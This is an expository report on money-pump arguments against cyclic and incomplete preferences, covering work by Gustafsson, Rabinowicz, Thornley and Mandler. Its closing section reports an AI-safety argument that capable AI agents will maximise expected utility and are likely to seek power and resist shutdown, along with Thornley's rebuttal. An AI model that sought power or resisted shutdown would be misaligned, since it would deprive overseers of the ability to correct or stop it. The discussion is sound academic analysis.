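Gustafsson compares such gambles with a dominance principle, which requires the event in which one gamble does better to have a positive probability. The agent can apply this principle to each pair.

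- **Gamble 1 against gamble 2:** on a 1 or 2 she gets three lumps instead of one, which she prefers. On any other roll she can't taste the difference. So she prefers gamble 1.
- **Gamble 2 against gamble 3:** on a 5 or 6 she gets three lumps instead of one, and otherwise she can't taste the difference. So she prefers gamble 2.
- **Gamble 3 against gamble 1:** on a 3 or 4 she gets three lumps instead of one, and otherwise she can't taste the difference. So she prefers gamble 3.

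She now has a strict cycle, and the waiter can charge her for swapping gambles before he rolls the die.

If the die is fair, all three gambles give her a one-in-three chance of each cup. She would be paying to change which numbers give her which cup, without changing her chances. This makes her preferences look foolish, but it also helps her resist the argument. If only the chances matter, she should be indifferent between the three gambles, and she could reject the dominance principle for preferences like hers.

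Mongin accepts the principle but doubts that it always applies, because the drinker herself has to believe that each event is possible. If she is certain that the die won't show 1 or 2, she has no reason to prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, and the strict cycle disappears. Mongin describes the remaining preferences as well behaved, but this seems to be a mistake. She still prefers gamble 2 to gamble 3 and gamble 3 to gamble 1, but is now indifferent between gambles 1 and 2, so her preferences are still intransitive. The waiter could also look for a device whose outcomes she believes are all possible.

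Mongin's deeper objection is that an agent's preferences may depend on which event occurs. He imagines a rock climber choosing between Mont Blanc (4,810 metres), Monte Rosa (4,633 metres) and Gran Paradiso (4,061 metres), who doesn't know how fit he will be in a year's time. He will find all three climbs equally dull if he is in excellent shape, and equally horrendous if he is in mediocre shape. He will prefer Mont Blanc to Gran Paradiso only if he is in fair shape, and even then he will be indifferent between either of them and Monte Rosa. Gambles that depend on his fitness therefore give him only one strict preference, and no cycle. Mongin shows that a cycle requires at least three strict preferences between options, counted across all the events.

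The obvious remedy is to use a roulette wheel instead of the climber's fitness. Mongin replies that each colour on the wheel still leaves the climber's fitness uncertain, so he has no definite preferences given that colour. This seems too strong, because if the climber's preferences already take that uncertainty into account, learning the colour gives him no reason to change them. The colour is unrelated to his fitness. Gustafsson's 2022 version also allows the outcome of a gamble to be uncertain, so a climb at unknown fitness can be one of the prizes. Mongin's objection is stronger if the climber ranked the mountains on the assumption that he would be in fair shape. He may then have no intransitive preferences once he takes his uncertainty into account, in which case the money pump would not work on him.

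## Money pumps against agents who look ahead

In 1986 the philosopher Frederic Schick objected that someone who sees a money pump coming will stop trading, since he "need not act as if he wore blinders" (quoted by Rabinowicz). By 2000 most philosophers seemed to agree. Rabinowicz had argued in 1995 that a sophisticated chooser escapes the pump, but in the autumn of 1997 he found a version that she doesn't escape.

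### One trade and no loss

To see why Schick's objection works against the standard pump, suppose the dean announces all his offers in advance. The professor holds contract A. He can swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A−, which is contract A less $20. If he refuses an offer, the dean makes no more. As before, the professor prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. He also prefers A− to B, and C to A−.

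A sophisticated chooser starts with the last offer and works back.

| Offer | Accepting leads to | Refusing leads to | His choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third: A− for B | A− | B | Accept |
| Second: B for C | A− | C | Refuse |
| First: C for A | C | A | Accept |

He makes the first swap, refuses the second and ends up with C. He has paid nothing, and he prefers C to the contract he started with.

The result holds even if he prefers A− to C. He would then accept the second and third offers, so accepting the first would lead to A−. He would therefore refuse the first offer and keep A. Rabinowicz shows that no pump of this kind can hurt a sophisticated chooser, however many options the cycle contains and however many times the exploiter plans to go round it. The professor can always keep what he has by refusing the first offer, and he accepts it only if he prefers what he correctly predicts he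 will end up with.

### An exploiter who keeps asking

Rabinowicz's new pump takes away the professor's power to end the series. The dean makes exactly three offers, whatever the professor says. Each time, the dean offers C if the professor is holding A, B if he is holding C, and A− if he is holding B. If the professor refuses, he hears the same offer again in the next round. The professor knows all this from the start.

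He might have to choose at any of seven points. The last two columns of the table show where each answer leads once he takes his later choices into account.

| Node | Earlier answers | Holds | Offer | Accepting leads to | Refusing leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A | C | A− | B |
| 2 | Accepted | C | B | A− | B |
| 3 | Refused | A | C | B | C |
| 4 | Accepted, accepted | B | A− | A− | B |
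| 5 | Accepted, refused | C | B | B | C |
| 6 | Refused, accepted | C | B | B | C |
| 7 | Refused, refused | A | C | C | A |

At nodes 4 to 7, the last round, he accepts because he prefers what the dean is offering and no more offers follow. At node 2, accepting B leads him to swap it for A− later, while refusing leads him to take B in the last round. He prefers A− to B, so he accepts. At node 3, by the same reasoning, accepting leads to B and refusing leads to C, so he accepts again. At node 1, accepting therefore leads to A− and refusing leads to B, so he accepts there too. He ends up accepting all three offers and paying $20 for the contract he already had.

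In the standard pump, the professor could keep his current contract by refusing an offer. Here, refusing an offer only saves him one swap, because he will accept every later offer. To keep A he would have to refuse three times, and he knows that he would accept the third offer. The voters who couldn't keep policy z in the earlier example were in the same position.

Rabinowicz proves by induction that this works for any number of options and rounds. Suppose the agent will accept every offer after the present one. Then accepting now takes him one step further round the cycle than refusing would, and he prefers each option to the one before it, so he accepts now too. The proof requires only that the charges never reverse any of these preferences. Because every offer will be accepted, the dean can decide which contract the professor ends up with by setting the number of rounds. The professor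 gets C after one round, B after two and A− after three. This holds whether or not the cycle is benign, because the professor never gets to choose from all the contracts at once.

### Trust after a mistake

This argument is weakest at node 3. The professor could get there only by refusing the first offer, which he should accept according to backward induction. Having made one mistake, he might reasonably expect to make others, but the argument works only if he would still choose rationally and trust himself to keep doing so. In the late 1980s, Ken Binmore and others raised this objection to backward induction in general.

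Gustafsson shows that without this assumption the professor could rationally refuse the first offer. Suppose he expects that if he accepted C, he would foolishly refuse B twice and end up with C. He also expects that if he refused C, he would choose sensibly afterwards and end up with B. Since he prefers B to C, he should refuse the first offer. Accepting it would then be irrational, so he would foolishly refuse B only after an irrational choice. These expectations are as consistent with each other as those in the table, and they leave him with B and all his money.

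Rabinowicz suggested that in a short series, an agent firmly committed to backward induction could explain away a past deviation as an isolated mistake. Dougherty (2014), in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, replies that a less confident agent might lose faith in his own rationality after a single mistake. Reaching node 7 is harder to explain away, because the professor gets there only by making two mistakes in a row. Dougherty also says Rabinowicz made a small mistake in claiming that the final node is the only one an agent must violate backward induction to reach. But Rabinowicz was writing about the standard pump, where this is true.

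Another objection to backward induction concerns games in which two players choose several times between cooperating and betraying each other. If betrayal is the better choice in any single round, backward induction implies that both players should betray from the start, although both would do better by always cooperating. The philosopher J. Howard Sobel answered that this reasoning is sound for perfectly rational players but matters little for games between ordinary people. That answer is enough for money-pump arguments, which concern agents who are perfectly rational apart from the preferences in question, but it doesn't explain why such an agent should trust himself after a mistake.

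### Paying to be left alone

In *A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (2001), Rabinowicz avoided the problem of trust but did not yet show how to exploit anyone. In his example, an agent who holds A can swap it for B, then B for C, then C for A+, which is A with a small bonus. A refusal ends the series. The agent would refuse the last swap because he prefers C to A+. Foreseeing this, he would refuse to swap B for C, because he prefers B, and so he refuses to swap A for B, because he prefers A. He keeps A and misses the bonus he would have had by accepting every swap.

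Nobody has taken anything from this agent. Gustafsson doesn't count missing a sure gain as a sign of irrationality, because even someone with orderly preferences must miss one if the offers keep improving forever and he has to stop to collect. Rabinowicz thought at the time that exploiting the agent would require the contentious assumption about trust.

He and Gustafsson later showed otherwise in *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020). In their Upfront Money Pump, the dean first invites the professor to pay $20 to keep A and hear no more offers. If the professor declines, the dean offers him B in exchange for A. If he declines again, the dean offers him C in exchange for A and then leaves.

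```
Node 1 --- accept ---> A−
   |
   +------ refuse ---> Node 2 --- accept ---> B
                          |
                          +------ refuse ---> Node 3 --- accept ---> C

|

+------ refuse ---> A
```

At node 3 the professor would take C, which he prefers to A. At node 2 he would therefore be choosing between B and C, and would take B. At node 1 he is choosing between A− and B, so he pays the $20. In effect, he is paying the dean not to offer him B. He could keep A for free by refusing all three offers, but he knows he wouldn't.

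Every choice that backward induction recommends in this tree ends the series. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz call such decision problems "BI-terminating", and they can defend the result with the weaker assumption that, at any node the professor can reach without choosing irrationally, he is still rational and trusts himself to be rational at any later node of that kind. They assume nothing about what he would do or expect after a mistake.

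The proof has two steps. The first shows that he can reach node 3 only by choosing irrationally at some point. Suppose he could reach it without doing so. At node 2 he would then expect to take C at node 3. But he prefers B to C, so refusing B would be irrational, and he can't reach node 3 without refusing B, which contradicts the supposition.

Next, suppose that he could reach node 2 without choosing irrationally. By the first step, the irrational choice on the way to node 3 must then be his refusal of B, so at node 2 he would take B. At node 1 he can therefore predict that refusing to pay would leave him with B. He prefers A− to B, so refusing would be irrational, which is another contradiction. So refusing the first offer is irrational, and he has to pay.

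Gustafsson and Rabinowicz argue that the agent may well expect to take B if he refuses to pay, and that paying is clearly rational given that expectation. They are responding to the suspicion that paying is irrational too, which would leave him with no rational choice.

The same proof fails against the persistent dean. If refusing the first offer there is rational, the professor will end up with B. To get a contradiction, one would have to show that accepting leads to A−. But if accepting is irrational, nothing guarantees what he would do afterwards. In the Upfront Money Pump, accepting ends the series, so there are no later choices to predict.

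The pump also works on longer cycles. The exploiter first offers to let the agent pay to keep what he has, then offers him each of the other options in turn, starting with the one just below his own in the cycle.

### A million dollars, one cent at a time

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz extend the series of offers so that the exploiter can extract any amount of money. In their example, the dean makes a little over a hundred million offers, each a cent cheaper than the one before. The professor can accept only one of them.

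| Offer | Contract | Price |
|---|---|---|
| First | A | $1,000,000.02 |
| Second | B | $1,000,000.01 |
| Third | C | $1,000,000.00 |
| ... | ... | ... |
| Third from last | A | $0.03 |
| Second from last | B | $0.02 |
| Last | C | $0.01 |

If he refuses all the offers, he keeps A for free. When the last offer comes, he would pay a cent to have C instead of A. At the offer before it, he would pay two cents for B, because refusing would lead him to buy C for one cent, and he prefers B to C even at a cent more. For the same reason, he would pay three cents for A at the offer before that, then four cents for C, and so on up the table. He therefore accepts the first offer and pays more than a million dollars for a contract he already had, so the dean never has to make the other offers.

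This requires that at every price, the professor would pay one more cent for the contract he prefers. Someone about to lose a million dollars might no longer care about academic rank. But the argument against cycles doesn't need such large sums, because Gustafsson holds that knowingly paying any amount for what one could have kept for free is a sign of irrationality.

A more basic objection is that the professor does nothing wrong when he pays. He can't secure A at node 1, because he can't make himself refuse the later offers, and A− is the best he can get. Gustafsson agrees that the choice is reasonable, but says the argument is aimed at the professor's preferences. Because they form a cycle, he can't count on himself to keep A. This reply assumes he will act on his preferences at each later node, which a resolute chooser would not always do.

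Schick also suggested that an agent might care about how he got an outcome. The professor might prefer A− to B in general, but prefer B to A− when he could have kept A for free. He could then refuse to pay. Gustafsson replies, as in the mountaineering example, that a rational agent may care about only some differences between outcomes. Otherwise, one could make any series of choices look consistent by describing the outcomes finely enough.

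### Refusing any path to a bad result

Ahmed (2016), in *Exploiting Cyclic Preference*, defends agents with cyclic preferences by giving them a policy of self-regulation. Such an agent considers every result his available plans could bring him and asks which ones he would accept if he could choose among them directly. If he can, he then avoids any choice that might lead, through rationally permitted steps, to a result he would have rejected.

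In the Upfront Money Pump, the possible results are A, A−, B and C. The lenient rule from the previous section rules out only A−, so if he self-regulates he does not pay. He keeps his $20 and ends up with B or C, because he would still swap A for C at node 3.

Gustafsson's main objection is that the proof by contradiction applies to this agent too. If the professor expects to take B at node 2, by refusing to pay he gives up A− for something he likes less. Ahmed and Gustafsson disagree about whether the possibility of keeping A should count against paying when the professor knows he won't keep it, as it does under self-regulation but not under backward induction.

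One of the two replies Gustafsson reports from Ahmed is that the self-regulating agent avoids exploitation even if backward induction shows him to be irrational. Gustafsson considers this irrelevant, because the question is whether cyclic preferences are rational. But it does show that cyclic preferences alone don't make an agent pay. He must also choose by backward induction, or at least not have a policy that overrides it.

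Ahmed's other reply is the principle that an agent, holding fixed what he would do later, should choose an option whose result he would have picked from the results of all the sequences open to him. Gustafsson objects that this principle can't support self-regulation because it is basically self-regulation again. He adds that agents who maximise expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, can follow both this principle and backward induction. Anyone who finds both attractive therefore has a reason to avoid cyclic preferences, but Ahmed can keep them by accepting his own principle without backward induction.

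### A pump for self-regulating agents

Gustafsson also designed a pump for self-regulating agents, in which every path leads to a result they would have rejected. He uses two chance events to create three equally likely cases, but a single die roll also works. Suppose the professor holds a ticket that will give him contract A if the die shows 1 or 2, B if it shows 3 or 4, and C if it shows 5 or 6. Before rolling, the dean offers to leave him alone for $20. If the professor refuses, the dean rolls the die and then offers, for $40, to swap the contract the professor has won for another.

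| | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | A | B | C |
| Pay before the roll | A less $20 | B less $20 | C less $20 |
| Swap after the roll | C less $40 | A less $40 | B less $40 |

If he prefers C less $40 to A, A less $40 to B, and B less $40 to C, he will accept the swap whatever the die shows. Before the roll, then, he can only choose between the second and third rows. Both give him an equal chance of each contract, but the third costs him twice as much, so he pays the $20. Self-regulation can't help him, because the policy forbids a bad result only if he can avoid it, and he would have rejected both rows in a direct choice, since he prefers the first row to either.

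This works only if the professor compares the rows by the chances they give him. He could instead compare them roll by roll, and then he prefers the third row to the first whatever the die shows. A dominance principle much like the one Gustafsson used to derive cycles from gambles implies that he should rank the third row above the first. He could then refuse to pay before the roll, accept the swap and be pleased with the result. Gustafsson points out that the two ways of comparing gambles contradict each other for anyone with these preferences, and concludes that the preferences are irrational. An agent who wants to keep his cyclic preferences could reply that he compares gambles only roll by roll, and the pump wouldn't work on him.

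### Pumps without backward induction

John Cantwell proposed a pump in 2002 that doesn't require the agent to predict his own choices. The professor first picks one of three pairs of contracts (A− and B, B− and C, or C− and A), and then chooses a contract from that pair. Whichever pair he picks, he takes the first contract, so he always pays for one that he could have had for free from another pair.

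Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, citing Ahmed, object that this isn't clearly exploitation. Suppose the professor starts with A and picks the third pair. He ends up with C−, which he prefers to A, and the dean has had to give up contract C to collect the fee, so nobody has clearly profited at the professor's expense.

Dougherty's pump avoids this problem by having the agent start with one of each item. Jones prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate, and she has a pint of each. An ice-cream seller offers her three trades. In the first, she gives up a pint of vanilla and a little money for a pint of strawberry. In the second, she swaps a pint of strawberry for one of chocolate, and in the third, a pint of chocolate for one of vanilla. If she accepts all three, she has one pint of each flavour again and less money.

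To decide about the first trade, she doesn't need to know what she will do about the others.

| Later trades she accepts | If she accepts the first | If she refuses the first |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Vanilla, strawberry, chocolate, less money | Two vanilla, one chocolate |
| Second only | One strawberry, two chocolate, less money | One vanilla, two chocolate |
| Third only | One vanilla, two strawberry, less money | Two vanilla, one strawberry |
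| Neither | Two strawberry, one chocolate, less money | Vanilla, strawberry, chocolate |

In every row, accepting gives her a pint of strawberry instead of a pint of vanilla and some money, and she prefers the strawberry. For similar reasons, she prefers to accept the second and third trades. She can see that accepting all three will cost her money, but each trade still looks worth making.

Dougherty admits that the argument applies to fewer cases than Rabinowicz's. It assumes that Jones's preferences between flavours stay the same however much ice cream she has. It doesn't apply to someone whose preferences are cyclic when she has one pint but transitive when she has two or more, or to someone choosing between things that don't come in units, such as the professor's jobs.

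The comparisons also assume that her first decision doesn't affect the later ones. If accepting the first trade would cause her to accept the other two, and refusing it would cause her to refuse them, she should compare making all three trades with making none. She would then refuse the first trade and keep her ice cream and her money. Dougherty suggests ruling this out by assuming that Jones's choices don't change her preferences and that she bases each decision solely on those preferences. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz reply that this isn't enough, because an earlier choice could damage her rationality. She might then turn down a trade just because she preferred to accept it, and that decision would still be based solely on her preferences.

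### The weaker assumption beyond cycles

*Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson 2026) constructs a pump for agents whose preferences contain no cycle. Like the Upfront Money Pump, it doesn't assume that a rational agent would expect to choose rationally after a mistake. An earlier argument of this kind, by Teddy Seidenfeld (1988), relied on the stronger form of backward induction.

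An ambiguity-averse person prefers bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds. Suppose one urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls, and another holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. Someone will draw a ball from each. She would rather bet on red from the known urn than on red from the unknown one, and she feels the same about black.

Now suppose that she will learn whether the two balls match before she learns their colours. If they match, a bet on either colour pays the same from both urns, so she no longer prefers the known urn for either colour. If they don't match, red from the unknown urn means black from the known one, and vice versa. Choosing between the urns for a bet on red is then the same as choosing between red and black from the known urn. If she doesn't prefer red there, she no longer prefers the known urn for a bet on red. If she does prefer red, she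 no longer prefers the known urn for a bet on black.

So at least one of her original preferences will disappear whether or not the balls match, and she can work out which one in advance. Elga and Gustafsson use this predictable change to get her to give up something she could have kept for free, and she gains nothing in return. Their proof assumes that she can rank every pair of bets before and after she learns whether the balls match.

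## Agents who cannot rank some of their options

Elga and Gustafsson's pump works on an agent who can rank every pair of bets, but people often can't rank the things they choose between. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley gives the example of someone who can have either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album. She prefers neither to the other, even if the egg comes with an extra dollar, so she has a preferential gap between them.

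Suppose she owns the egg. A dealer offers her the album for it, and she knows that if she accepts, he will offer to return the egg for the album and a dollar.

```
Node 1 --- refuse ---> egg
   |
   +------ accept ---> Node 2 --- refuse ---> album
                          |
                          +------ accept ---> egg, less $1
```

She may accept the first offer because she doesn't prefer the egg to the album, and the second because she doesn't prefer the album to the egg less a dollar. If she accepts both, she has paid a dollar for an egg she could have kept for free. Looking ahead helps her little, because she can't use backward induction to predict which option she would pick at node 2. Thornley credits this pump to the philosopher Ruth Chang, who suggested it in 1997.

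An agent with a preference cycle has to pay in the Upfront Money Pump, but the egg's owner can refuse at either node. If she stops after the first swap, she has an album she doesn't consider worse than the egg, and the dealer has an egg he may not have wanted. Gustafsson calls such a pump "non-forcing" and considers it an implausible way to exploit anyone. A dealer who valued the egg and the album equally could try it without risk, but he would have to hope that she made the choices that suited him.

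The dealer could instead start by letting her choose between two pairs of options. One pair offers the album for free or the egg for a dollar, and the other offers the egg for free or the album for a dollar. Whichever pair she picks, she may end up paying a dollar for something she could have had for free from the other pair. But she may also take the free item, so he still can't count on getting her dollar.

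### The Precaution Money Pump

Gustafsson tries to force the loss with a precaution principle, under which an agent shouldn't give up an option for a later choice that might leave her with a soured version of it and can't leave her with anything she prefers to it. The egg's owner should therefore refuse the album at node 1. Refusing protects her from Chang's pump but lets the dealer exploit her with a longer series of offers.

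| Node | Offer | Result if she accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pay $1 to keep the egg and hear no more offers | Egg, less $1 |
| 2 | Pay $2 to keep the egg and hear no more offers | Egg, less $2 |
| 3 | Swap the egg for the album | Album |
| 4 | Swap the egg and $1 for the album | Album, less $1 |

Accepting any offer ends the series, and if she refuses all four, she keeps the egg for free. Assume a difference of a dollar or two never makes her prefer the egg to the album or the album to the egg. She reasons backward from the last offer.

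- **Node 4:** She has a gap between the egg and the album less a dollar, so she might take either.
- **Node 3:** Accepting gives her the album. Refusing leads to the egg or to the album less a dollar. She doesn't prefer either of these to the album, and one of them is worse, so she should take the album.
- **Node 2:** Accepting gives her the egg less two dollars, and refusing leads to the album. She has a gap between these, so she might do either.
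- **Node 1:** Accepting gives her the egg less a dollar. Refusing leads to the egg less two dollars or to the album. She doesn't prefer either of these to the egg less a dollar, and one of them is worse, so she should pay.

At node 1, she pays a dollar for the egg she already had, so that she won't pay two dollars later. Gustafsson also shows, by the same kind of proof by contradiction as before, that this result doesn't depend on how she would behave after a mistake.

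The pump needs two assumptions about preferences that the pumps for cyclic preferences didn't. The first is that her preferential gap is symmetrical, so that if taking a little money off the egg doesn't give her a preference between the egg and the album, taking a little off the album doesn't either. Gustafsson defends this by saying that her perplexity is about the comparison itself. The second is the precaution principle, which he derives from Chang's pump in five steps.

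1. Accepting both of the dealer's offers is irrational, because she pays for what she could have kept for free.
2. If a series of choices is irrational, and the agent's preferences and beliefs are not, then at least one choice in the series is irrational.
3. Buying back the egg at node 2 isn't irrational. The free egg is no longer available, so by separability it doesn't matter.
4. So the irrational choice must be giving up the egg at node 1.
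5. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent will in fact do later. So giving up the egg is irrational even if she goes on to keep the album.

One could reject the second step and say that the series is irrational although no single choice in it is. Gustafsson replies that a ban on the whole series would then never require her to do anything differently at any moment. The conclusion is odder than any of the steps. If she swaps the egg for the album and keeps it, she has apparently made a mistake, even though she considers the album no worse than the egg.

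It seems odder still if she always settles such choices in the same way and knows that she would keep the album. Gustafsson replies to this objection that his argument makes no assumptions about what she expects to do. He thinks the objection is appealing because of a different idea, that departing from her usual way of settling such choices would be irrational. That idea would block his argument, but it contradicts separability.

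Separability is therefore the assumption most open to dispute. The pumps for cycles need it too, but rejecting it is much harder to defend there. The professor with cyclic preferences would have to turn down a contract he prefers because of an earlier plan. The egg's owner only has to base her choice on the past when she can't rank her two options.

### Remembering what one has refused

Thornley's defence is a rule that an agent who has turned down an option should never later choose anything she likes less than that option. In Chang's pump, the egg's owner can accept the album, but she can't then buy back the egg for a dollar, because she has already turned down the chance to keep it for free.

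The rule also protects her from the Precaution Money Pump. If she reaches node 4, she has already turned down the album, so she won't take the album less a dollar and will keep the egg. So at node 3 she is choosing between the album and the egg, and may take either. At node 2 she won't pay two dollars to keep the egg, because she has already refused to pay one. She therefore knows at node 1 that if she refuses to pay, she will end up with all her money and either the egg or the album. Neither is worse than the egg less a dollar, and the egg is better, so she refuses.

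Thornley proves that the rule never makes such an agent act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming and she uses backward induction. Suppose she turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. She prefers Y to Z, but the rule forbids Y because she prefers X to Y. By transitivity she also prefers X to Z, so both options are worse than X. She would have foreseen this and taken X, so she can never face this choice.

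The proof doesn't cover agents with preference cycles. In the Upfront Money Pump, by the last offer, the professor would have turned down contract B, which he prefers to C. The rule would then forbid him to take C, so he would be left with A, the contract he started with. He would keep his money, but only if he were willing to refuse C even though he prefers it to A.

### Keeping what one has

The economist Michael Mandler had defended a simpler policy of this kind almost two decades earlier. Under it, an agent who can't rank her options keeps what she has unless someone offers her something clearly better. In the *Introduction* to his book *Economics without Preferences* (2025), he explains that if such agents choose arbitrarily, they endanger goals they do have, such as having more money. Keeping what they have removes the danger. The egg's owner would refuse the album, so the dealer could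 never sell her own egg back to her.

This policy would explain some behaviour that economists usually count as irrational. People often demand more to give up a thing than they would pay to get it, a pattern called the endowment effect. People asked about the environment also value preventing a little more pollution much more than cleaning up a little existing pollution. Mandler (2025), in *The Rationality of Choice*, argues that such patterns are consequences of rationality. Someone who can't say exactly what a thing is worth to her will need a high price before selling is clearly better than keeping it, and a low price before buying is clearly better than going without.

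Behavioural economists usually explain the same patterns by saying that a person's preferences change with what she owns. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, objects that this treats one person with different possessions as several agents, so nobody can say whether her decisions make her better or worse off. If her preferences are incomplete and unchanging, one can say that keeping the status quo serves her interests, and there is no reason to expect her to stop doing so over time.

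An observer who saw only her choices might still think she had a preference cycle. She keeps the egg when offered the album, keeps the album when offered the egg plus a dollar, and always takes the egg plus a dollar over the egg alone. No dealer can make money from this cycle, because she refuses to trade in two of the three choices. In *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice*, Mandler (2005) treats intransitive choices as ones that incomplete preferences can make rational.

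Gaps in people's preferences might only be comparisons they haven't made yet. Gustafsson understands a preference as a disposition to rank two options in a certain way if one were to compare them. On this view, complete preferences require only a method for ranking any two options, just as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing every sum. Mandler disagrees with him about whether everyone has such a method. He thinks that even a well-informed person facing clear alternatives may have no true preference to discover.

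Mandler's policy can make an agent miss a gain that Thornley's rule lets her take. Suppose the dealer offers to swap the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg plus a dollar. If she moves only to what she clearly prefers, she will refuse the first swap and miss the dollar. Under Thornley's rule she can accept both swaps, since she never has to take anything worse than what she has refused.

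### A rule for whole plans

A formal version of the rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, ensures that the agent never misses such a gain. It uses two tests to determine which plans she may follow at each point in a decision tree.

The first test compares only the plans still available. It removes every plan whose result she likes less than that of another available plan. It then removes any plan if she is indifferent between its result and that of a removed plan. For example, if she is indifferent between tea and coffee and has rejected coffee in favour of coffee with cake, she should reject tea as well, even if she can't rank it against the coffee with cake. If several plans are left, the second test removes any that was less choiceworthy than another of them at an earlier point.

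In Chang's pump, the album and the egg less a dollar both pass the first test at node 2. The free egg at node 1 rules out the egg less a dollar but not the album, so she has to keep the album. The rule therefore uses past options only to choose among options that pass the first test, and it never tells her to take an option when she prefers another that is available.

A naive chooser who follows this rule through a tree without chance nodes provably never has to abandon an acceptable plan. At any later point, the plans she may follow are exactly those she could have chosen at the start that are still open to her. So she can't end up with a result she likes less than one she could have had. This rules out paying for the egg, and also keeping only the egg when she could have had it with a dollar.

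This holds even if her preferences aren't fully transitive, as long as they contain no loop in which she considers each option at least as good as the next and strictly prefers at least one option to the next. This condition excludes all three patterns of intransitive preference from the beginning of this report, but it allows her to consider A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, while having a gap between A and C.

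The result extends to trees with chance nodes if the agent's preferences stay the same and the probability of an event doesn't depend on what she plans to do after it. For a sophisticated chooser, the result holds without the condition about probabilities. She still needs the second test, because in some trees applying only the first leaves her with a worse result than she could have had.

### Steering without a loss

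An agent who follows such a rule can choose differently from the same options, depending on what she turned down earlier. Suppose two people with the same preferences must each choose between the egg less a dollar and the album less a dollar. The one who earlier turned down the free egg will take the album, and the one who earlier turned down the free album will take the egg. Each ends up with something she doesn't consider worse than what she refused, so neither has been exploited.

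Mandler's policy gives even more power to whoever controls the order. Suppose a controller hands the agent one option and then offers her each of the others in turn in exchange for whatever she is holding. She swaps only for something she prefers, so if he hands her the egg or the album first, she keeps it. In general, he can get her to end up with any option that isn't worse than another on his list, by putting it first.

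He can't do more than that if her strict preferences are transitive. Suppose she ended up with X but preferred Y, another option on the list. She must have either given up Y or refused it. If she gave it up, each swap from Y to X gave her something she preferred, so she prefers X to Y, which contradicts the supposition. She can't have refused Y while holding X, because she would have taken it. If she refused Y while holding some other option, Z, she later moved from Z to X by swaps she preferred to make, so she prefers X to Z. Since she also prefers Y to X, she prefers Y to Z and would have accepted Y.

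So her choice depends completely on the order, but nobody can use the order to take her money or leave her with something worse than another option on the list. By contrast, a myopic chooser who counted aspects could be led to an option worse in every respect than one she had given up, because her preferences formed a cycle. Order-dependence alone is therefore poor evidence that someone is vulnerable to a money pump.

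### Is a past refusal a sunk cost?

Gustafsson objects to rules of this kind on the grounds that the past shouldn't matter. Once the egg's owner holds the album, she can no longer have the egg for free, and the chance she gave up is a sunk cost. She should consider only the options she still has, and she doesn't prefer the album to the egg less a dollar. If she buys the egg back, he says, she has reason to regret giving it up but not to regret buying it back.

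He discusses a closely related defence he calls the Conservative Approach, in which an agent follows the plan she has adopted unless she prefers to depart from it. He grants that this approach never requires her to act against her preferences, and that it would block the Precaution Money Pump if rationality required her to follow it. But he doesn't see what would be irrational about departing from the plan. Suppose she planned to keep the egg and has reached node 4. At the start, her only reason for not planning to take the album less a dollar was that she could have the album for free. At node 4 she no longer can, so that reason no longer applies.

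This shows that her preferences at node 4 don't require her to keep the egg. They don't require her to take the album less a dollar either, and she has to pick one. Honouring sunk costs is usually a mistake because it leads people to do things they would otherwise prefer not to do, such as sitting through a dull film because they paid for the ticket. The egg's owner can consider her past without giving up anything she prefers, and doing so protects her from the dealer.

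*Choices without preferences* (2025), an article in *Psychological Review*, separates evaluating options from implementing one's preferences when they don't settle what to do. On this view, having refused the free egg affects only how she picks, and doesn't make buying the egg for a dollar any worse in her eyes. The article argues that sensible people with incomplete preferences will use conservative policies when they pick, and it explains some apparent cases of the sunk cost fallacy this way.

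Gustafsson could accept that she *may* consult her past but deny that she *must*, and his argument requires only the denial. If buying back the egg would be rational, then by his five steps giving it up was irrational, however sure she was that she would never buy it back. A defender of gaps has to say either that she ought to follow her policy, which means rejecting separability, or that a policy she reliably follows is enough to make the first swap reasonable. The second answer seems more natural, because it is hard to see why she should guard against a choice she knows she won't make. In either case, a dealer won't get a dollar from someone who follows such a policy.

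### Whether capable AI agents will have complete preferences

Thornley wrote his essay against an argument that was common in discussions of AI safety. Proponents of the argument claim that certain "coherence theorems" prove that an agent is liable to choose plans worse than others it could have followed, unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. They reason that highly capable AI agents won't choose such plans, so it will be possible to represent these agents as maximising expected utility. Many add that such agents are likely to seek power and resist being shut down.

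Thornley replies that no such theorems exist. The best-known candidate is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that one can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences over gambles are complete and transitive and satisfy two further axioms. That theorem isn't about exploitation. Arguments like Ramsey's about the rain tickets are, but they restrict an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. Another candidate, the complete class theorem, concerns plans that are worse than others, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

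That leaves money-pump arguments, which aren't theorems because they depend on debatable assumptions, for example that the agent won't remember what it has refused. Gustafsson uses them to argue that rationality requires complete preferences, but the argument about AI depends on the prediction that capable agents will have them. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms rely on completeness, so they fail without it. The argument against strict cycles still holds, because the Upfront Money Pump works even if the agent can't rank all its other options.

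John Wentworth and David Lorell conclude in *Why not subagents* that an agent that avoids inferior plans must be a utility maximiser. They picture an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee in which each member has a complete ranking and can veto any trade. Such a committee would keep the egg when it could have had the egg plus a dollar, because a member who ranked the egg above the album would veto the first swap. The members could all do better by agreeing in advance to allow certain swaps, and enough such agreements might make the committee act as if it had a single complete ranking. Thornley replies that Wentworth and Lorell consider only a short-sighted veto rule, and that an agent following a different rule can avoid inferior plans even if its preferences stay incomplete.

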